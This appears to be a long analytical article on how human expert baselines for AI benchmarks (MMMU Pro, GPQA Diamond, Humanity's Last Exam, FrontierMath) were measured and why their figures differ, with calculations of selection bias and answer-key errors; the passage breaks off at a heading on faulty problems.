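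Readers can easily compare a model with the wrong row of the table. LLM Reference's *mmmu pro*, another collection of scores, gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.2% according to Vals AI and 80.5% according to Google. The site attributes the difference to Vals AI's prompt, which tells models to reason step by step. The number of options is a likelier explanation if Google used the standard ten, because GPT-4o lost 10.7 points when Yue and colleagues went from four options to ten. The 88.2% is higher than the ten-option estimate for the best students, 85.4%, but slightly lower than their four-option figure of 88.6%.

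## GPQA: expert scores of 65%, 70% and 81% on one benchmark

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One question is how far apart in energy two short-lived quantum states must be for an experiment to distinguish them. "Google-proof" means that the questions should be hard for a clever non-specialist even with a search engine. People with or working towards a PhD in another field got only 34% right, despite having full web access and spending an average of over half an hour on each question, as Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*.

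Developers mostly report scores on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Unlike MMMU, where the published human scores at least come from one test, GPQA has several expert figures in circulation. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65%, OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives 70%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, gives 81.2%. They come from different people or different questions:

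| Figure | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Experts hired by GPQA's makers as validators | Everything the makers had collected, before filtering |
| 74% | The same experts, with admitted mistakes counted as correct | The same questions |
| 81.2% | The same group of experts | Diamond |
| 69.7% | Experts with PhDs, recruited later by OpenAI | Diamond |

Artificial Analysis therefore has the wrong set of questions beside its 65%, which it presents as the experts' accuracy on Diamond.

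### How the validators worked

One of GPQA's makers described the process in a post on an NYU website. An expert in the field answered each new question, its writer could then revise it, and a second expert answered the revised version. Three non-experts also tried it. The experts had or were pursuing PhDs in the question's field, and the project paid them almost $100 an hour on average. The dataset cost about $120,000.

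The post gives a rough time budget of 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert's attempt and 20 for each non-expert's. In practice, the non-experts averaged more than 35 minutes, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. The experts probably spent less time on each question than the non-experts did, so their 65% may be lower than they could have scored with more time.

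### From 65% to 74%

When an expert's answer differs from the key, either of them may be wrong. The makers read through all the experts' responses to see which. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had explicitly described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement with the key gives

65% + 0.25 × 35% = 73.75%, or about 74%

The 74% figure estimates how many questions have a defensible answer. It isn't a test score, because it gives experts credit for recognising their mistakes afterwards, which neither exam candidates nor models get. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe it as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions that the experts had found to be flawed. According to the benchmark's makers, however, the experts had found the mistakes in their own answers.

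It is not always easy to separate an expert's mistake from a flaw in the question. On one quantum-computing question, the first expert admitted to a careless mistake and liked the question a lot. The second pointed out that the question wrongly referred to the Kraus operators of a state, which actually describe a process that changes a state. One of the formulas was also wrong. A physicist who contacted the makers after the release could still tell which option they meant.

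How to interpret the experts' 65% score depends on how many of the questions were sound. If all of them were, the experts knew 65% of the answers. If only 74% were sound, and all the experts' correct answers were to those questions, they got 65 / 74 = 88% of the sound questions right. That would be another expert score close to 90%, but it assumes that the experts admitted every mistake they made.

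### The rule for Diamond

According to the NYU post, a question could enter Diamond if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to answer it incorrectly. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* specifies that at most one of the three non-experts could answer correctly.

Other descriptions leave out the second route. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that both experts had to answer correctly, and so does *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical search for faulty answer keys. Under that rule, the two experts would by definition have scored 100% on Diamond. Stanford HAI reports 81.2% for them, so the makers must have used a looser rule.

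It also gives an idea of how often they did. Every Diamond question has at least one correct expert answer. If a share x of the questions has two, the experts' score is

x + (1 − x) / 2 = 81.2%, so x ≈ 62%

On the other 38%, or about 75 of the 198 questions, one of the two experts answered incorrectly and the makers attributed the error to a slip. The count is approximate because no whole number of correct answers out of 396 (2 × 198) gives exactly 81.2%, and the makers may have averaged slightly differently.

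However good or bad the validators were, this rule could only have given them a score between 50% and 100%.

### What selection does to the experts' score

To illustrate the size of the bias, suppose a team collects 1,000 items. Half are easier items that 90% of experts answer correctly, and half are harder items that 40% answer correctly, so the average score is 65%. Two experts answer every item independently, and the team keeps only the items that both got right.

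| | Easier items | Harder items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Both experts right, so kept | 500 × 0.9² = 405 | 500 × 0.4² = 80 | 485 |
| A fresh expert's correct answers on the kept items | 364.5 | 32 | 396.5 |

The original two experts score 100% on the 485 remaining items. A new expert of equal ability who took no part in the selection would score 396.5 out of 485, or about 82%. So about half of the rise from 65% to 100% is real, because most of the harder items have gone and the test is easier for any expert. The other half is an artefact of keeping items that both original experts happened to answer correctly, including 80 harder items of which a new expert would get only 32 right.

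The looser rule produces a milder version of the same bias. In the example, exactly one of the two experts is right on 330 items. If the team readmits nine in ten of these, the original experts score 81% on the enlarged set and a new expert scores 71%. These scores are close to the real 81.2% and 69.7%, but the match is weak evidence because the two levels of difficulty are made up, and nine in ten is a lot to readmit if experts admitted only a quarter of their mistakes.

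In the other direction, the writer revised each question after the first validator saw it, so a fresh expert gets improved wording. That would raise the fresh expert's score, though probably not by ten points.

### Why non-experts did worse than guessing

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collects human scores to place people and models on a common scale, lists a score of 21.9% for the non-experts on Diamond's 198 questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. They were the same capable, well-paid people who had scored 34% overall, and a lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score below chance.

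Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so the non-experts' score on it could not exceed 33%. If three people guess at random, there is a 42% chance that all of them are wrong and a 42% chance that exactly one is right. On the questions that meet the Diamond condition, they would therefore average half a correct answer out of three, or 17%. If each person instead had a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, the average on the questions that meet the condition would be 20%.

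The published 21.9% is slightly above that figure, so selection alone can explain the low score. A new group of equally capable non-experts would probably do better on Diamond, and would reach 34% if all the questions were equally hard for them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* notes that the question writers also designed the wrong options to tempt non-experts. This may have lowered the score a little further.

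### The experts OpenAI recruited

Only OpenAI's figure comes from people who had no part in choosing the questions. The company wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its reasoning model o1, that it had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 was the first model to surpass them. It added that this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

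The announcement doesn't state the experts' score, how many experts took part, how long they had, whether they could search the web or whether each answered only questions in their own field. A news report in *Nature*, quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, put the score at "just under 70%", and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 69.7%. A score of 69.7% equals 138 correct answers out of 198, which would fit one expert answer per question. This is weak evidence, because about one in five percentages with one decimal place would match some number of correct answers out of 198.

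For a single answer to each of 198 questions, Miller's formula gives OpenAI's experts' score a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% range of about 63% to 76%. The validators' 81.2% is well outside that range. Selection is the most likely reason the validators did better. Better qualifications can't explain it, since OpenAI's experts had PhDs and some validators were still working on theirs. OpenAI's experts may also have been less motivated or less well matched to the questions, which the announcement doesn't rule out.

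Two experts checked each Diamond question, so most should be sound, yet the new experts still scored only 69.7%. This suggests that when the original experts scored 65% on the unfiltered questions, most of the errors were probably their own, and that their accuracy on sound questions was probably well below 88%. These conclusions are inferred, not measured, and Diamond may be harder for experts because it leaves out questions that outsiders found easy.

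In OpenAI's results, o1 scored 77.3% with a single attempt and 78.0% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The 78% in *Nature*'s report seems to be the majority vote. Its single-attempt scores by subject were 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI did not break down the human experts' scores by subject, and it is quite possible that its chemists outscored o1 in chemistry while its physicists scored far below it in physics.

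### Model scores since 2023

| Model | Score | When reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | November 2023 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | September 2024 | OpenAI |
| o1 | 77.3% | September 2024 | OpenAI |
| o3 | 87.7% | Late 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | December 2025 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | October 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

OpenAI's 2025 post compares GPT-4's score of 39%, from when the benchmark was released in 2023, with an "expert baseline of 70%". That baseline comes from OpenAI's own test of experts, which the company first announced ten months after the release. The expert score available in 2023 was 65%, measured on different questions.

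If the expert score is taken as 69.7%, o1 was the first model to beat it, in September 2024. Stanford HAI uses 81.2% and names o3 as the first model to beat experts. The 11.5-point difference in the human score moved the date by only a few months because models were improving so quickly.

The model scores are fairly trustworthy. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared its own Diamond results for eight models with published scores, seven from the models' developers and one, for Mistral Large, from a third-party evaluator. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. But the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could have missed slightly inflated published scores. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got averages from 74%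 to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance with only 198 questions.

### How high the ceiling is

The NYU post puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%. Its author guesses that the true share is near the top of that range, because a faulty question could enter the set only if an expert chose the keyed answer for the wrong reason. Later model scores support the guess. If a quarter of the keyed answers were wrong, a model could reach 96% only by reproducing most of the question writers' mistakes. It might do so through contamination, or because the mistakes are predictable, as in the quantum-computing question, but that seems very unlikely on forty-odd questions.

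*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* looked for items where weaker models answer almost at random while stronger ones converge on an option other than the keyed one. In Diamond it flagged 6 of the 165 items it analysed. The paper still treats those keys as correct and suspects that the models fell for tempting wrong options. If all six keys were in fact wrong, the score ceiling would be

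(165 − 6) / 165 = 96.4%

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a study of models that must answer with little time to reason, reports a manual check of three Diamond items. Independent evidence indicated that one item's answer key was wrong, and another item was ambiguous. The third listed the same wrong option twice, which would not lower a well-informed test-taker's score. Three items are too few to estimate an error rate, especially if the checkers picked them because they looked suspicious. The highest achievable score is probably between 96% and 99%, so faulty keys can explain only a few of the 30 points that OpenAI's experts lost.

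GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3%, misses about seven questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. On Vals AI's leaderboard of September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45% and xAI's Grok 4.6 is third with 94.70%, a gap of one and a half questions. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on Diamond because the benchmark is saturated, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among "Legacy Evaluations". OpenAI wrote that it built FrontierScience, a harder set of science problems, because earlier science benchmarks were largely multiple-choice, saturated or not centred on science.

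### The fairest figure

The best human comparison for a model's score on Diamond is 69.7%, because it comes from the same 198 questions and the people who answered them had not helped to select them. The 81.2% overestimates how another expert would do. The 65% doesn't have that problem, since it dates from before the makers filtered the questions, but it should be compared with model scores on the same unfiltered set, which developers rarely report.

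OpenAI's figure of about 70% is poorly documented, and chance alone could shift it by six points either way. It also applies only to questions that at least one specialist had already answered correctly. A typical expert might do worse on graduate-level questions in general, including those where specialists disagree.

The choice of expert score matters most for models in the middle of the range. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's leaderboard, 65 score above both Diamond figures and 42 score below both. The remaining 31, including o1 at 73.2%, beat OpenAI's experts but not the original validators. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, scores 15 points above even the inflated 81.2%.

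## Humanity's Last Exam: where the figure of 90% for experts comes from

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has no measured human score, although several websites list one. The benchmark has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025 and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026).

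Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, biology and medicine for 11%, and chemistry for 7%. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

### How the makers chose the questions

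Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The makers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question was offered co-authorship of the paper.

Before a specialist could submit a question, it was tested on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed.

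Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then scored the questions against a rubric and suggested improvements. They came from Outlier, Scale AI's platform for hiring specialists, according to the official leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Scale AI, 2025). Unlike GPQA's validators, who had to answer each question themselves, HLE's reviewers could see the writer's answer and solution. They did not have to verify the solution in full, and according to the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they could skip the check if it would take more than five minutes. Their approval means that a question looked suitable, but it doesn't measure how many experts could answer it.

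After the release, the makers paid members of the public to report errors. They also removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search, and replaced some of the removed questions with others they had held in reserve. The set has had 2,500 questions since April 2025.

### The claim and its missing source

In August 2025, Galileo, a company that sells tools for testing language models, published Bronsdon's blog post *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*. Bronsdon (2025) wrote that human experts reach nearly 90% on the same questions as the models, and cited "the benchmark's research findings" as the source. The post isn't reliable, because it attributes the score to graduate students in one place and to experts in another, and it puts the best models below 30% in some paragraphs and above 80% in others.

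Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) repeated the figure in February, saying that experts score "around 90% in their respective domains" but citing no source. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* said more vaguely that "humans excel".

The *Nature* paper does not contain the 90% figure. Its main results table lists eight models and no people, and Scale AI's leaderboard also lists only models. Steel.dev's benchmark registry gives the human score for *Humanity's Last Exam* as "N/A", and IntuitionLabs correctly notes that the study did not directly measure an overall human score.

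"Humanity's Last Exam" describes a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier". This presumably means that at least one expert, the question's writer, knows the answer to each question. Measured that way, the nearly 1,000 writers as a group score 100% by definition, because a question counts as solved if any of them can answer it, and its writer also supplied the answer key.

The 90% may come from a mix-up with MMLU. Dan Hendrycks worked on both benchmarks, MMLU's estimate for experts is 89.8% ("nearly 90%"), and articles about HLE usually mention MMLU as the exam HLE was meant to replace, as Bronsdon's post does several times. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the same number is given for HLE even though no test supports it.

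### The students who checked the key

The makers came closest to testing people when they checked the answer key. Before the release, they recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The sample was 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper and 300 according to the preprint. The makers used the results to find common faults, corrected or removed similar questions, and ran a second round on a new sample.

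When a student flagged an error, the student, the writer and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. From these audits, the makers estimate an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions. No whole number of questions out of 200 or 300 gives exactly 15.4%, so the makers must have adjusted the raw count or left out some questions.

Subtracting 15.4% from 100% gives 84.6%, but this is not a human score, because a student who got a question wrong and then accepted the writer's explanation would presumably count as agreeing. The 74% for GPQA has the same problem. The *Nature* paper does not report the share of questions that the students answered correctly before any discussion, which would have been a human baseline, though only for students and on a small sample.

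### Whose score it could be

Even with a large budget, it would be hard to define a single human score for this exam. Suppose it consisted of 100 subjects of equal size, and a specialist answered 80% of the questions in her own subject and guessed on everything else. If 24% of the questions are multiple choice with five options, guessing yields 0.24 × 20% = 4.8%, since it is almost impossible to guess a short answer. Her score would be

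0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 4.8% ≈ 5.6%

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% when the exam came out. A specialist could answer some questions in neighbouring fields as well as their own, but nobody knows enough subjects to score anywhere near 90%. Compared with individual people, models may well have been ahead from the start.

The 90% claim therefore makes sense only if each expert answers questions in their own field, as Live Science's wording implies. To test it, someone would have to sort the questions by field and hire several experts for each who had not written or reviewed any of the questions. With three experts per question, an hour for each attempt and GPQA's pay of roughly $100 an hour, this would cost

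2,500 × 3 × $100 = $750,000

That is more than the $500,000 the makers spent on prizes, and an hour may be too short for some of the mathematics.

The organisers of such a test would also have to decide how narrowly to define each expert's field. The right expert for the hummingbird question could be any biologist, an ornithologist, or one of the few people who have dissected a hummingbird's tail. Scores would rise as the field narrowed, and in the narrowest case the only expert would be the person who wrote the question. MMMU avoided this difficulty by using college-level questions on material that a student of the subject can be expected to have covered, whereas HLE's question writers could draw on their own unpublished research.

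### What removing the questions that models solved does to the gap

In the first results, models scored far below experts, but some of that gap comes from how the makers selected the questions. In an invented example, a model and an expert each answer 1,000 draft questions, and the makers keep only those the model gets wrong. Within each type of question, the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

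| | Routine | Specialised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Model correct | 450 | 150 | 600 (60%) |
| Expert correct | 450 | 300 | 750 (75%) |
| Kept | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Model correct on kept questions | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Expert correct on kept questions | 45 | 210 | 255 (64%) |

The gap grows from 15 points to 64, although neither the model nor the expert has changed. The expert's score drops somewhat because the remaining questions are harder on average, while the model's falls to zero because the rule removes every question it got right. GPQA's selection favoured experts more directly, since its makers kept questions that their validators had answered correctly.

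The models used to filter HLE's questions still scored above zero because they don't always give the same answer twice. GPT-4o, for example, got 2.7%. The *Nature* paper says that the low scores are partly by design and that small gains near zero mean little. The filtering lowers newer models' scores less, because their mistakes overlap less with those of the 2024 models. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science.

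### FutureHouse's audit

Filtering against models also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%. This is only an illustration, since some of the attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but it shows how filtering can turn a modest error rate into a high one. Reviewers who spend five minutes on a question will not catch all the wrong keys.

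In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 text-only questions in these subjects. An AI agent called Crow searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also assessed answers.

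FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicts 29.3% of the answers and supports 51.3%. The other 19.3% depend on assumptions or opinions. Thompson quotes these figures in *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* (2024, since updated) and notes that they are extrapolated. The percentages match 44, 77 and 29 questions out of 150, so the specialists probably judged about 150 questions. In that case the 29.3% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

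FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

### The makers' reply

The makers commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which several reviewers checked each question and its writer could respond. The review found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When they counted a question as disputed if any reviewer dissented, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They conclude that a single reviewer is not enough, because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

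They also object to judging answers against the published literature. Some questions draw on the question writer's own experiments, and there may be no published paper that confirms the results. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer who looks for the best answer overall may wrongly reject the one marked correct.

These are fair points, and a conflict with one published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. But the writers had a stake in defending their questions, and even according to the reply, experts dispute almost one answer in five.

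*HLE-Verified*, a recheck by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives some support to the higher estimate. They combined specialists' judgments with repeated attempts by several models, and accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. They corrected another 1,143, sometimes changing only the written solution, and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, they judged 38.2% of the answers to be wrong. If biology and medicine questions passed at the same rate as the whole exam, about 28% of the answers in those subjects would be wrong (0.733 × 38.2%). The same calculation gives 27% for mathematics, so the problem may extend well beyond the subjects that FutureHouse examined. However, the pass rate could differ a lot between subjects, which would change both results.

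One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the larger model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The answer key originally gave a figure below 100%, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. In theory the figure is exactly 100%, so a model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong.

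Corrections raised the scores of the models tested by about 8 to 12 points on the exam's text-only questions. On the questions whose wording or answer the Alibaba team had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%.

### Can experts score 90%?

The different estimates imply these score ceilings:

| Source of the estimate | Questions | Wrong or disputed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Whole exam | 15.4% | 84.6% |
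| Makers, several reviewers | Biology, chemistry, health | 18% | 82% |
| Makers, one dissenter enough | Biology, chemistry, health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse, contradicted answers | Chemistry, biology | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| FutureHouse, all unsupported answers | Chemistry, biology | 48.7% | 51.3% |

All of them are below 90%. Experts who give a different answer from the key lose the point, even if the key is wrong.

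If 18% of the chemistry and biology answers are disputed, as the exam's makers estimate, a chemist or biologist who got every undisputed question right would still have to match the key on 44% of the disputed ones to reach 90%. If 29.3% are disputed, as FutureHouse estimates, they would have to match it on 66%. Neither is plausible, because most of the exam's questions are not multiple choice. Experts could average 90% in these subjects only if fewer than about one in ten answers were disputed, which is well below both estimates.

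Thompson goes further and puts the probable ceiling for the whole exam at 51.3%, or at about 26% based on the Alibaba recheck. Both figures are too low, and models have since scored far above them. For the first, Thompson applies a result from chemistry and biology to every subject and assumes that nobody can match the key on a question that depends on assumptions. For the second, Thompson treats every question that needed any correction as unanswerable, even when only the written solution was wrong.

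### The scores of late 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. If those tools include web search, the model could find the exam's questions and answers, which are public, unless the developer blocks the pages that contain them.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt at every question, without tools, and uses another language model to compare the answer with the key. Its October 2026 announcement, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The standard error is about 1.5 points.

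The 74.2% and the 68% can't show which model is better, because the questions and the conditions differ. Even scores on the original exam are not always comparable. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses only the exam's 2,158 text-only questions and lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on them.

Models also differ in how far they are from the ceiling on the original exam and on HLE-Diamond. If the ceiling on the original exam is 84.6%, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is about ten points below it, and the model answers 74.2 / 84.6 = 88% of the sound questions correctly, assuming that it never matches a faulty answer key. HLE-Diamond should have fewer faulty keys, in which case most of Claude Opus 5.5's misses on 32% of its questions are genuine mistakes.

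There is no evidence that a model scoring 74.2% on HLE is 16 points behind human experts, as the supposed expert score of 90% would suggest. The experts OpenAI recruited scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, where every question has four options. Most HLE questions have no options, and the makers chose them because o1 and other models had failed on them. It would be surprising if a typical specialist did better than 74.2% on questions from across their field. A specialist working on exactly the topic of each question might, but no one has run either test.

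## FrontierMath: one competition and human scores from 19% to 52%

Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath has human scores from a test held under published conditions. Epoch AI released the benchmark in late 2024 as a set of several hundred original mathematics problems written by mathematicians. The answer is usually a large integer or a complicated exact expression, which a computer can check and no one could realistically guess. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private, which limits contamination. The original set has three tiers of difficulty, roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level, and Epoch later added a harder Tier 4. At launch, Epoch reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems.

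### Eight teams at MIT

The competition took place on 30 March 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath competition*. In its write-up of the results, Epoch AI reports that around forty people took part at MIT, in eight teams of four or five. They had to show exceptional ability, for example with a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

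The prizes were $1,000 for first place, $800 for second and $400 for third, and everyone else received $150. The announcement promised a prize pool of $10,000, which suggests that every member of a winning team got the full amount, since three teams of four or five would have received between $8,800 and $11,000 in total. The money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* lists a grant of $70,000, which also paid for other work on the benchmark.

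Sixteen of the problems were "advanced" and covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The other seven were "general" problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt. Epoch dropped an eighth general problem because its author turned out to be one of the competitors.

FrontierMath covers more fields than any mathematician knows well, while models are trained on text about all of them. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so it picked problems that needed little background or suited the people taking part. Epoch acknowledges that this favours the humans. It thought models were very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth of knowledge is counted too.

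Even so, no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. Epoch counted someone as a specialist in a field if they named it as their preferred subject and either had a graduate degree in it or were working on a PhD in it. Most teams were about half undergraduates and had only two or three specialists. Epoch would have preferred teams made up entirely of specialists, but it recruited mostly from the Boston area.

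The scoring may also have lowered the teams' reported percentages. A correct answer earned two points on an advanced problem and one on a general problem, and teams got a bonus point for each of the five categories in which they solved anything. The first correct answer in an advanced field was therefore worth three points, so a team competing for the prize money had good reason to spend time on hard problems. Epoch reports the percentage of problems solved, which gives no extra credit for hard ones.

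### What the teams and the model solved

Epoch gave the same problems to o4-mini-medium, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini with its reasoning effort set to medium. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Problems solved | Share of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical range for a team | 3 to 6 | 13% to 26% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Solved by at least one team | 8 | 35% |

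An average of 19% means that the eight teams gave 35 correct answers out of a possible 184 (8 teams × 23 problems). All 35 were to the same eight problems, each of which was solved by more than four teams on average. The model solved five of those eight, and neither it nor any team solved the other 15.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but this is unlikely to have given its model an unfair advantage, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems without that access.

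The model's lead over the average team is 0.6 of a problem. With Miller's formula, the standard error of its score is

√( 0.22 × 0.78 / 23 ) ≈ 8.6 points

or three times the lead. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 23 runs from about 10% to 42%, which includes the average team, the best teams and all the teams combined. Because everyone answered the same problems, a paired calculation would give a smaller error for the difference, but one problem is still worth 4.3 points. Had the model missed one more, it would have scored 17% and finished behind the average team. Epoch calls the two results roughly on par, and the data can't support more than that.

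The 19% is also the score of an average team, not an average mathematician. Four or five people who divide the problems and check each other's work will usually solve more than any one of them would alone in the same time.

### One attempt against eight

The 35% score includes every problem that at least one of the eight teams solved, so its closest model equivalent would be pass@8. The model's 22% is a pass@1 score, so the comparable human score is 19%.

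Guessing doesn't inflate the 35%, because there is almost no chance that any of eight people guessing at random would get a FrontierMath answer right. On a four-option GPQA question, the chance that at least one of them would is 90%.

Epoch didn't report a pass@8 score for o4-mini-medium on the 23 problems, but later experiments on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 indicate how much extra attempts help. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives these results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web:

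| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |

With eight attempts instead of one, GPT-5 solved 1.4 times as many problems and ChatGPT Agent solved 1.6 times as many. The same factors would raise o4-mini-medium's score from 22% to between 31% and 35%, which is seven or eight problems, about as many as the eight teams solved together. This estimate is rough because the models and the mix of problems are different.

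For the teams, the factor was 1.8. It was higher than the model's probably because eight teams are more varied than eight runs of one model. If only three teams had a topologist, a topology problem got only three serious attempts. Pooling the teams gives people several tries at each problem, which is unfair to the model, but it also fills the gaps in each team's expertise, as Epoch had wanted from the start. Because the average team had too few specialists and the pooled score allows too many tries, Epoch estimated human performance on these problems at around 20% to 30%, between the average and pooled scores.

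### Reweighting to the full benchmark

The competition had a larger share of research-level problems than FrontierMath as a whole. To estimate a human baseline for the full benchmark, Epoch calculated the score in each tier separately and then weighted the tiers by their share of the benchmark:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the competition | 17% | 13% | 70% |
| Share of the full benchmark | 20% | 40% | 40% |
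| Problems in the competition | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Solved by at least one team | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Solved by o4-mini-medium | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The solved counts here are inferred from Epoch's percentages, and they are the only plausible combinations that fit. For the pooled teams the calculation is

4/4 × 20% + 2/3 × 40% + 2/16 × 40% = 20% + 26.7% + 5% ≈ 52%

The average team's score comes to around 30%, which it would reach by solving, for example, 2.4 problems in Tier 1, 1.2 in Tier 2 and 0.8 in Tier 3.

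If the inferred counts are right, the model solved as many of the 19 harder problems as all eight teams combined. The difference between its 22% and their combined 35% comes from three undergraduate-level problems that it missed and at least one team solved.

The sample is small, and reweighting makes the score depend even more on individual problems. The three Tier 2 problems carry 40% of the score, so each is worth 13 points, compared with 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. If any team had solved the third Tier 2 problem, the pooled baseline would be 65% instead of 52%.

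Epoch tested the method by applying it to the model, whose score on the full benchmark it already knew. The result was

1/4 × 20% + 2/3 × 40% + 2/16 × 40% ≈ 37%

but o4-mini-medium had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch suspected that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than others in the same tiers, which would make sense, since it had picked them to be accessible. If they were easier for people to the same degree, the human figures should shrink in the same proportion, from 30% and 52% to about 16% and 27%. Chance is another possible explanation, because the reweighted 37% has a standard error of about 12 points.

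Epoch said it wasn't sure the adjustment was "really any good", but still gave 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline. It also compared results on only the eight problems that needed no more than undergraduate knowledge. The model and the average team each solved around half of these, and the pooled teams solved 75%. The same competition can therefore yield a human score of 19%, 30%, 35%, 52% or 75%, depending on the choice of problems and how the results are aggregated.

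### Faulty problems

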